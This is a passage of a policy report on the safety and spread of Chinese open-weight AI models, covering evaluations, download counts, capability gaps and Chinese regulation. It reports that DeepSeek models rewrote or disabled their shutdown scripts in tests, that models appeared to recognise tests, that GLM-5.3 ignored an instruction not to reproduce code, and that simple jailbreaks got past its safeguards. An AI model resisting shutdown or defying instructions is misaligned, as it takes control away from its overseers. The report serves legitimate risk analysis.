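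Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High", the level in its safety rules that marks a serious increase in risk. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger gpt-oss model had not reached High in either domain. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might slightly raise the biological capabilities available in open models. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

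This design suits a government that wants a capability limit. The testers had tried to get the most out of the model, so their conclusion didn't depend on refusals lasting. In the terms of the capability floor, they estimated C + U before publication, whereas a test of the unmodified model measures only C.

The estimate reflects only the training methods and tools OpenAI could try in August 2025, but people may still improve gpt-oss with those of 2027. The comparison with o3 is also not evidence about stronger models. By February 2026, according to *TamperBench*, leading closed developers had warned that their models might be crossing dangerous thresholds, and the best open models were only several months behind. A reassuring test of gpt-oss therefore doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro would pass the same test.

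Other developers now use Chinese releases as part of their baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam's results in biology with those of twelve open models, eight of them Chinese, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The developer rated Beam's effect as "Limited" in biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Tse and colleagues want developers to treat worst-case fine-tuning tests as necessary before an open release. They also want auditors to have full access to the weights and internal states. They judge that off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of changes users can make.

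### Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published on 25 November 2026, is the most detailed outside safety evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model so far. It covers the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek released on 13 August. DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings.

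The evaluation runs to 84 pages and contains 36 tests, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Of these, 16 measure what the model can do, 13 how it tends to behave and 7 how well it resists attack. The tests cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

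V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology it beat human baselines on some tests, and Concordia thought it might lower the knowledge needed for tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. It showed limited ability to copy or improve itself.

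Behind service-side safeguards, V4 Pro was as safe as or safer than comparable open models, but it broke safety rules much more often without them. When attackers adapted their prompts to get round its refusals, its safety scores dropped by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 across areas. Service-side safeguards improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. People who download the weights get none of that improvement unless they install their own safeguards.

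The loss-of-control tests produced the result that drew the most attention. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes a simulated work environment containing a script that would switch the model off once a task was done. The model rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases without service-side safeguards and in 12% with them. In one run, it changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

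Concordia's public summary does not give the number of test cases these percentages are based on, so their precision is unknown. If 40% meant 10 cases out of 25, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. If it meant 200 out of 500, the range would be roughly 36% to 44%.

Concordia also warns that the model often appeared to recognise this kind of test. Faisal reports signs of this in 80% of the runs without service-side safeguards. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from one doing real work, so the 40% figure cannot predict how often V4 Pro would resist shutdown in normal use. Even if the model edits a script, whoever runs the computer can still stop the program or cut the power.

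A separate evaluation suggests that a model's response to shutdown depends heavily on its instructions. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested DeepSeek's smaller V4.1 Flash in October without funding or special access from the company. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but this fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The near match with Concordia's 40% may be a coincidence, because the models and tests were different and Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API. Because an explicit instruction made so much difference, the behaviour looks more like a strong tendency to finish the task than a fixed aim of staying switched on, and Fangcun's researchers interpret it similarly. Someone running a downloaded copy can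 still give it bad instructions.

Concordia also tested V4 Pro through an API, without access to the model's internals. Its results therefore describe the model roughly as DeepSeek published it, and a version fine-tuned for harm could behave much worse. Concordia recommends testing such versions in the guidelines it wrote with Z.ai staff.

The evaluation appeared more than three months after the model's release, too late to affect the decision to release it. Tencent, by contrast, had two outside firms test its Hy4 model before release (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*). DeepSeek's December policy requires some stronger models to undergo tests without service-side safeguards before the company publishes their weights (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*).

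## How widely Chinese models have been copied, and what happened when publishers withdrew models

Downloaded copies keep their abilities after their safeguards fail, so a government that regretted a release would want to know how many copies exist and who holds them. No one records this, so researchers track a model's spread through public sites' data on how often people download it, how many modified versions they upload, and how much text they buy from companies that run it. Chinese models have led American ones on all three measures since 2025, but the size of the lead varies a lot with the method.

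### Counting downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million, nearly twice as many as Meta's Llama.

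*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found a much narrower lead. It included image, speech and video models, counted at most one download per user per day, and looked only at models less than a year old. More than half of the downloads went to models from unaffiliated individuals and international online groups, some of whom mainly repackage other people's work. Alibaba's video model Wan 2.1, for example, was among the ten most downloaded models only in a version repackaged for the image-making program ComfyUI. The count therefore probably understates the Chinese share. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41% for a later twelve-month period.

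| Count | Period | Models covered | Chinese share | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | All types, created in that year | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | Year to March 2026 | All types | 41% | Not given |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 language models | 56% | 35% |

These figures don't measure how many copies exist. Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files, and many developers have automatic tests that fetch a small model every time they change their code. DeepSeek-R1 had 24.8 million recorded downloads by May 2026. Many of these must have been repeated or partial requests, because 24.8 million full copies, at 8 bits per parameter, would fill about 17 million terabytes.

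Automated traffic may also exaggerate the recent trend. Lambert and Brand filtered unusual spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from the daily records they used afterwards. China's lead grew from 23 million to 428 million downloads in the unfiltered part of the series. Still, the other measures of use they checked moved in the same direction, so automated traffic is unlikely to explain all of the growth.

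Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Across all types of model on Hugging Face, those under 1 billion parameters took 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion took 1%, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes the company's August report. One small model for comparing sentences was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. Such models hardly matter to a government worried about weapons or cyberattacks. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, eight of the ten most downloaded by May 2026 were Chinese, and five of those eight came from DeepSeek.

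The logs also miss copies. A company can download a model once and install it on thousands of machines, and people can get it from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. This may partly explain why Alibaba's own figure is so high. Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that the company claimed more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months. In an average month, that is over three times what Lambert and Brand recorded on Hugging Face in February, when Qwen3.5 had just come out.

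### Counting derivatives

Derivatives are better evidence that people used a model. In November 2023, 10% of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted came from Chinese models. By February 2026 the share was 70%, almost all of it from Qwen.

Estimates of how many Qwen derivatives exist range from 100,000 to 300,000. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, put the number at more than 100,000 in March 2026. Hugging Face counted over 113,000 that month, or over 200,000 including every model whose uploader had tagged Qwen. Its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, gave a total of 151,448 and a growth rate of 180 to 210 a day. At that pace the total would have passed 170,000 by early December. Alibaba again gave the highest figure, claiming more than 300,000 in August.

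Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a copy. Lambert and Brand leave out models with five or fewer downloads, and files that merely convert a model to a format such as GGUF, used to run models on personal computers. This makes sense for measuring innovation. But a recall would also have to reach those files, and Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, according to The AI Wire.

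The count also misses derivatives whose origin nobody recorded, because Hugging Face builds its family trees from what uploaders declare. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models and found that a third had no model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analysed more than 800,000 models and estimated that only about a fifth had a card naming their direct parent. It proposes working out parentage from the weights. Investigators could use such a method only on files they can obtain, such as public ones.

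### Use on other companies' machines

Many people use open models through companies that host them, without downloading the weights. Lambert and Brand obtained usage figures from OpenRouter, the marketplace for hosted models. Among the ten most used open models each month, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. DeepSeek had 31.1%, and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2% with a model it had released in December. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero within seven months.

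OpenRouter's customers may not be typical. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use its data because the service has a limited range of models and users, and is skewed toward models that are hard to buy elsewhere. The percentages also leave out closed models, so they don't show that Chinese labs supply most of the AI text people buy.

American companies distribute Chinese weights as well. NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1* presents R1 as ready for commercial use, and Dell's model catalogue carries DeepSeek's description of it. The AI Wire reports that most American releases above 100 billion parameters now build on Chinese models. These companies are under US jurisdiction, so the Chinese government alone could not make them drop a model.

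### The family of Qwen2.5-7B

Alibaba published Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, in September 2024. It also published Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, which had 133.8 million recorded downloads by May 2026. Qwen's page for the original model shows 683,940 downloads in one month.

Thousands of people have built on the pair. Hugging Face listed 2,625 fine-tunes under the Instruct version, including githubear's *Qwen-2.5-7B-BLOCK-FT*. That model has a blank description and had four downloads in a month, yet someone has made a compressed version of it, the fourth generation of the family. The page for another fine-tune, spiwar's *Model Card for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*, gives a total of 2,984, presumably because the page is more recent. spiwar trained the model on a dataset named after Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5, both released in 2026. If the data came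 from those models, spiwar was using them to improve a model from 2024.

The family also includes adapters, small files of changes that work only with the original weights. Hugging Face listed 548 adapters on the page for Raina's *Qwen2.5-7B OpenHermes V1* (2026) and 650 on a page by DuoNeural. Neither count is dated, so both are approximate.

| Where copies are | What is there | Who could remove it |
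|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Two originals, about 3,000 listed fine-tunes, 550 to 650 adapters, compressed versions | Hugging Face, or each uploader |
| Ollama, a service for running models at home | A 4.7 GB compressed copy | Ollama |
| GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site | A mirror | GitCode |
| Nvidia's model catalogue | The Instruct version | Nvidia |
| Private computers and company servers | Unknown | Each owner |

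Ollama's page for *qwen2.5:7b-instruct* shows a figure of 33.2 million, which is apparently a download count and may cover all sizes of Qwen2.5. Hugging Face's logs would not include any of these downloads. GitCode's mirror is useful in China, which blocks Hugging Face. The mirror has the original model's name, but the text below it describes the Instruct version, so an inspector who searched by name could easily misidentify it. NVIDIA lists the Instruct version under the Apache 2.0 licence.

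A handful of companies could therefore remove most of the public copies, whether or not the uploaders agreed. Alibaba would have to persuade the companies to do so, because the Apache licence grants its permissions irrevocably. The recall would then depend on an unknown number of private owners deleting their copies, and any of them could keep a 4.7 GB file on a memory stick.

DeepSeek-R1 would be harder to trace because some of its influence is on models in other families. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on R1's answers, and by May 2026 it had 24.7 million recorded downloads, almost exactly as many as R1. That model's weights descend from Qwen, so a search for models descended from R1's weights would not find it.

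### What happened to withdrawn models

Publishers have tried to take back weights several times, for different reasons.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent copyright notices against copies and download tools on public sites, but the torrent, which let downloaders pass the file to one another without a central server, kept working. Within another week, a programmer had published llama.cpp, software that ran the model on an ordinary laptop. People now use llama.cpp to run Chinese models with trillions of parameters.

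Meta's licence did affect people who wanted to stay within the law. The academics who built Vicuna, a popular chatbot based on Llama, at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so users had to obtain Meta's weights themselves. Companies had reason to avoid a model they could not legally sell. This lasted until July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use.

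A Microsoft team released WizardLM-2 under the Apache licence in April 2024, then took it down about a day later, explaining that it had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. Users who had already downloaded the weights put them back on Hugging Face almost at once, as the licence allowed. Microsoft never released a 70-billion-parameter version that the team had promised but not yet published when it withdrew the model.

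In August 2024, Runway, an American video software company, deleted the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face without giving a reason. The model had been public for almost two years. The deletion broke programs that fetched it from Runway's address, but other accounts posted replacements within days. Longpre and colleagues list two repositories of Stable Diffusion 1.5 among the five most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Both must be re-uploads, since the model predates that period. Together they drew 3.5% of the downloads in that group, more than DeepSeek-R1.

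In a fourth case, Microsoft built the larger version of VibeVoice, a speech generator, on Qwen2.5-7B and released it in August 2025. In September the company disabled the project's code page, saying people had used the tool in ways it had not intended, and the larger model's weights disappeared from Microsoft's Hugging Face account. Copies soon appeared under other accounts.

Chinese labs have mostly moved to the looser licences that Meinhardt and colleagues describe. A lab that tightened its terms would struggle to enforce them on derivatives, because people who upload derivatives don't always pass on the licence. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives tend to have more permissive licences than their parent models, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms.

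Some models may be easier to recall than the ones in these cases, which people remember because the models were popular. About 86% of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to The AI Wire, and an obscure derivative could well vanish if its host deleted it early. The withdrawn models were also much smaller than today's largest. Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes up a few gigabytes, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size, so fewer people are likely to keep a spare copy of K3, though one surviving copy is enough for a model to spread again.

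Withdrawing a model quickly would help only a little. Lambert and Brand report that Qwen3.5-35B, a model small enough to run on a powerful home computer, had 822,000 recorded downloads in its first week. Even if nine in ten came from automated systems, more than 80,000 would remain. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within a day, which was too late to prevent copying.

### What the counts leave unknown about misuse

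Download logs don't record what people do with a model, so the closest thing to a count of risky copies is the number of models with their refusals removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" in July 2026. That figure is not limited to Chinese models. The company removed one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others stayed up.

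Even this count measures the opportunity for harm rather than harm itself. Some people remove refusals to study them, or because a model keeps declining legitimate work. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company tried to use leading closed models to analyse the attack code, but their safeguards blocked the request. It instead ran a compressed copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, The AI Wire reports. Download logs don't show whether someone downloaded GLM-5.2 for defence or attack.

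The danger also does not rise in proportion to the number of copies. A million people who summarise documents with a small Qwen model add almost nothing to the risk of a biological attack, while one capable group with a single copy of a stronger model might add a great deal. Better evidence would have to come from investigations that identify the model used in an attack, which is hard when the attacker runs a private copy.

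## Tests of what released Chinese models can do, and how far they trail closed ones

Investigators seldom learn which model an attacker used, so governments test the released models directly. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency. Their results matter for any later limit because a government can withhold only abilities that downloadable models don't yet have. Downloadable models improved sharply at cybersecurity in the summer of 2026.

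### Kimi K3 and the simulated company

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 while it was still only a hosted model. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

One of their tests was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model has to write the most powerful exploit it can, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing V8 to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

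The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the full attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude from that one success that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it access to the network. With only one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulation is also easier than a real network because it has no defenders, triggering an alarm has no consequences, and its designers made sure it could be completed.

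The institutes call their assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. They also switched off the service-side safeguards on the American models, to compare what the models can do rather than what customers could get from them. K3's safeguards did not stop the exploit writing or the network attack.

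Low prices partly make up for lower ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of one long attempt at The Last Ones at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, although V4-Pro got less far on average.

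### GLM-5.3 and working exploits

K3 led the open models at hacking for only a few weeks. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and several groups have since run it on ExploitBench.

| Model | CAISI, alone or with UK AISI | Japan's AI Safety Institute | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open, June 2026) | 21–24% | 21% | – |
| Kimi K3 (open, July 2026) | 32% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 (open, August 2026) | about 61%, best of three attempts | 52% | 54% |
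| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38% | 33% | – |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 41% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 57% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | – | – | 78% |

The figures for the earlier closed models come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and Z.ai's own figures come from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The testers used different settings, so small differences between columns mean little, but the rise from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is far larger.

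The Japanese institute nearly missed how well GLM-5.3 could write exploits. On 2 October it had reported that advanced exploit writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It then tested GLM-5.3, which at first scored 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2. The testers found in the logs that the model had never submitted its work to the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). They changed three settings, mainly affecting how the software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it. The score rose to 8.34, and GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven tasks. Running all 41 tasks cost about $680.

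The institute warned against reading too much into this because it had run V8 by itself, without the protections of a complete browser, and because the flaws were public, so the model may have seen solutions during training. An experiment by Epoch AI answers part of the first objection. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaw from each fix and wrote attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer and steal saved passwords. Starting from a fix is still much easier than finding an unknown flaw.

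Irregular, an AI-security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 longer, multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed 3 at least once and refused none (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). This was Irregular's best result for an open model. The company had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

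In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. On the defensive side, Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 flaws that it says the model found in 269 open-source projects.

Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The best open model for general work is therefore probably not the best one for hacking. It is unclear how long the reduction would survive fine-tuning, since other safeguards added after training have held up poorly.

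### Biology and loss of control

Tests of biological risk are fewer and provide weaker evidence of real ability. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI graded compliance and detail but did not check whether the answers were right, so a model that confidently gave wrong instructions would look dangerous.

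The safety organisation SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Concordia AI's biology results for DeepSeek V4 Pro are consistent with these findings.

General science scores are even closer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI recorded 91% for GLM-5.2 and 93% for Mythos Preview. Scores this close to the maximum can't distinguish between strong models, and answering exam questions is very different from growing a pathogen in a laboratory. But if ability in biology follows general scientific knowledge, there may be little of it left for a later limit to withhold.

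The risk of losing control of a model is harder to express as a gap in months, because it depends on what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. Concordia AI and Fangcun AI had seen DeepSeek models resist shutdown. Irregular found a milder problem in GLM-5.3, which repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answer even though Irregular had told it not to. A weaker model may ignore instructions more often than a stronger one, so a model that is six months behind is not necessarily less likely to ignore them.

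To escape human control, a model would also need to carry out long plans by itself, and The Last Ones gives some indirect evidence about this ability. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it stalled because it lacked a hacking skill needed at that point or because it could not keep a long plan going.

### Two measurements of the open-closed gap

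In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models on general benchmarks. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

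The gap follows a sawtooth pattern. It grows by one day each day and falls when a lab publishes something better:

gap on day t = gap at release + days since release

On Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 trailed closed models by 130 days at release and Kimi K3 by 95. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 175 days when it was released on 1 December.

Epoch AI measured hacking ability with a separate, cyber version of its general index, the ECI. The ECI combines many benchmarks into a single score, and the cyber version does the same for security tests. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the best open model on the cyber index in October 2026, with a score similar to those of closed models six to seven months earlier.

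| Measure | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General, Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| General, Epoch AI | Leading open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Cyber, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Cyber, UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

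Timing explains part of the difference between Raschka's estimate of three months and Epoch's of six to seven. In Epoch's newsletter of 23 October, *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) compared "today's" best open model with closed models from six to seven months earlier. If they were counting back from October, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of March or April, so it was only about four or five months behind when it came out in August. Epoch's estimate also predates K3.1 Pro, though that model may not have changed it much, because its maker had reduced its hacking ability.

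The two measures also track different closed models. UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. When the leading models improve sharply in one field, followers can fall further behind in that field while keeping up in others. But Chinese models don't always lag most in cybersecurity. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, which came out two months after those jumps, show a longer gap in general ability than in hacking.

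The measured gap may depend as much on the choice of benchmark as on the subject tested. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Labs can tune a model for a public test or train on its answers by accident. Results on CAISI's unpublished PortBench, in which a model must rewrite software in another programming language, show the same pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it and GPT-5.5 78%, while the two were within about four points on GPQA. An index built largely from public tests may therefore understate how far open models trail closed ones.

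The gap has mostly narrowed in cybersecurity. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In May 2026, three months before GLM-5.3 appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

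All these methods can miss models that closed labs have built but not released. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so he leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders. If a lab finishes a model three months before selling access to it, an open model that seems three months behind is six months behind the best model in existence. Chinese labs usually release a model's weights much less than three months after its hosted launch. For K3.1 Pro, the delay was 12 days from the launch that Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* on 23 October.

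### How long Beijing would have to decide

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 an American lab announces a closed model with an ability that Beijing considers unacceptable in public hands, and that open models are six months behind. An open equivalent could then be public on 5 June 2027. Beijing would have less than six months to decide, because people improve models after downloading them and officials need time to issue an order. The table uses illustrative figures of two months for the equivalent progress users can add and one month for issuing the order.

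| What has to happen | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Stop a model that has the ability at release | 5 June 2027 |
| Stop a weaker model that users could improve to the same level | 5 April 2027 |
| Decide, leaving a month to issue the order | 5 March 2027 |

Three of the six months pass before any debate begins, which leaves Beijing three to confirm the ability, consult the labs and decide. If the gap were 64 days, as it was for K3.1 Pro, an equivalent would arrive on 7 February, and the last date for a decision would have been 7 November, about a month before the announcement. A government facing a gap that short would need a rule already in place, such as one that automatically delays the release of any model that scores above a set level.

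Something close to this has already happened. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, describing it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. About four months later, GLM-5.3 achieved a similar score on ExploitBench. It was far behind Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, but that would not have helped an official who wanted to keep Mythos Preview's level of ability out of public hands.

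Several things could shorten the catch-up time. A lab can improve a model without training a new one from scratch. K3.1 Pro came out just over three months after K3 and probably uses the same base with a lot of extra training. Labs may also train for the ability directly, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese labs are tuning open models for security work. Distillation can help once the closed model is on sale. The six-month figure is an estimate with a wide spread, so if catch-up times are as likely to fall below it as above, a deadline set at six months would be too late about half the time.

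Secrecy doesn't give Beijing more warning. If the American lab had kept its model private for three months before the announcement, Chinese labs would be nine months behind, but Beijing would still learn of the ability only six months before an open equivalent was released. Restricting access to the model also makes it harder for Chinese officials to check the lab's claim.

Better defences against distillation might lengthen the gap. The commentator 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Chinese labs published only lighter "Flash" models for about three months after late July 2026, and that some people blamed American companies' new measures against copying. He takes K3.1 Pro as evidence that Chinese progress does not depend on distillation alone. Distillation may matter more for some abilities than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests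 it as a possible reason for K3's weakness at exploits. That would make sense if hosted models refuse to write exploits, because a model trained on their answers would then have no exploits to learn from.

By Raschka's count, the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, and a Chinese ban would not cover it. If the same gap held for the dangerous ability, and the US government did nothing, the ban would delay an open equivalent from June to about September 2027.

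## Chinese rules on publishing models and security research before October 2026

A government with only a few months to stop a release will mostly have to use powers it already has. Until October 2026, when China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on AI models, Chinese AI law dealt mainly with services offered to the public in China, and much less with files that companies publish worldwide.

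### The 2023 rules on AI services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI in July 2023, and they took effect that August. According to the English text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the Measures cover anyone who uses the technology to provide content-generating services to the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads the scope the same way. BOE, the display maker that adapted open models to detect screen defects, would therefore need no approval under the Measures for a system used only in its own factories.

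Providers must use training data and foundation models from lawful sources. When they discover illegal content, they must stop generating it. They must also act against users who break the law, cutting off their service if necessary. Inspectors can ask providers to explain their training data and algorithms. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, officials can order it to suspend the service.

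Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing only from services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators seem to read this requirement broadly. The newsletter chinapolicy counts 748 filed services by the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year, and another 435 registered applications. Since November 2025, a national standard has also set basic safety requirements for generative AI services. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated the standard in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "GB/T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, but a company that wants its filing to succeed has good reason to follow it.

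### Whether a weights file is a service

The Measures do not mention open weights, but their definitions suggest that publishing a model is not in itself a service. Article 22 defines generative AI technology as models that can generate content, and a provider as someone who uses that technology to offer a service, including through an API. A lab that uploads weights has shared the technology, and whoever runs the model generates the content. Many of a provider's duties, such as cutting off users who break the law, would also make no sense for a publisher.

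A regulator determined to block a release could argue that a download page open to mainland users is a service provided by "other means", which the definition also covers. The argument is strained, but a Chinese lab that relied on defeating it would be taking a risk.

| What a company does | Do the 2023 Measures apply? |
|---|---|
| Runs a chatbot for the mainland public | Yes, with a filing if it could influence opinion |
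| Offers a model to the mainland public through an API | Yes |
| Uploads weights to Hugging Face or ModelScope | Probably not |
| Fine-tunes downloaded weights for internal use | No |
| Builds a public app in China on downloaded weights | Yes, to the company running the app |
| Hosts downloaded weights abroad for foreign customers only | No |

The Measures make whoever runs a public app responsible for it, even if another company trained the model. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* describes a copyright case in which the Hangzhou Internet Court took a similar approach. The defendant's platform offered LoRA models (small add-ons that adapt an image generator to a particular subject) that users could use to make pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The court held the platform liable for contributing to infringement because the platform had modified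 an open-source model for specific uses, served end users directly and profited from the results.

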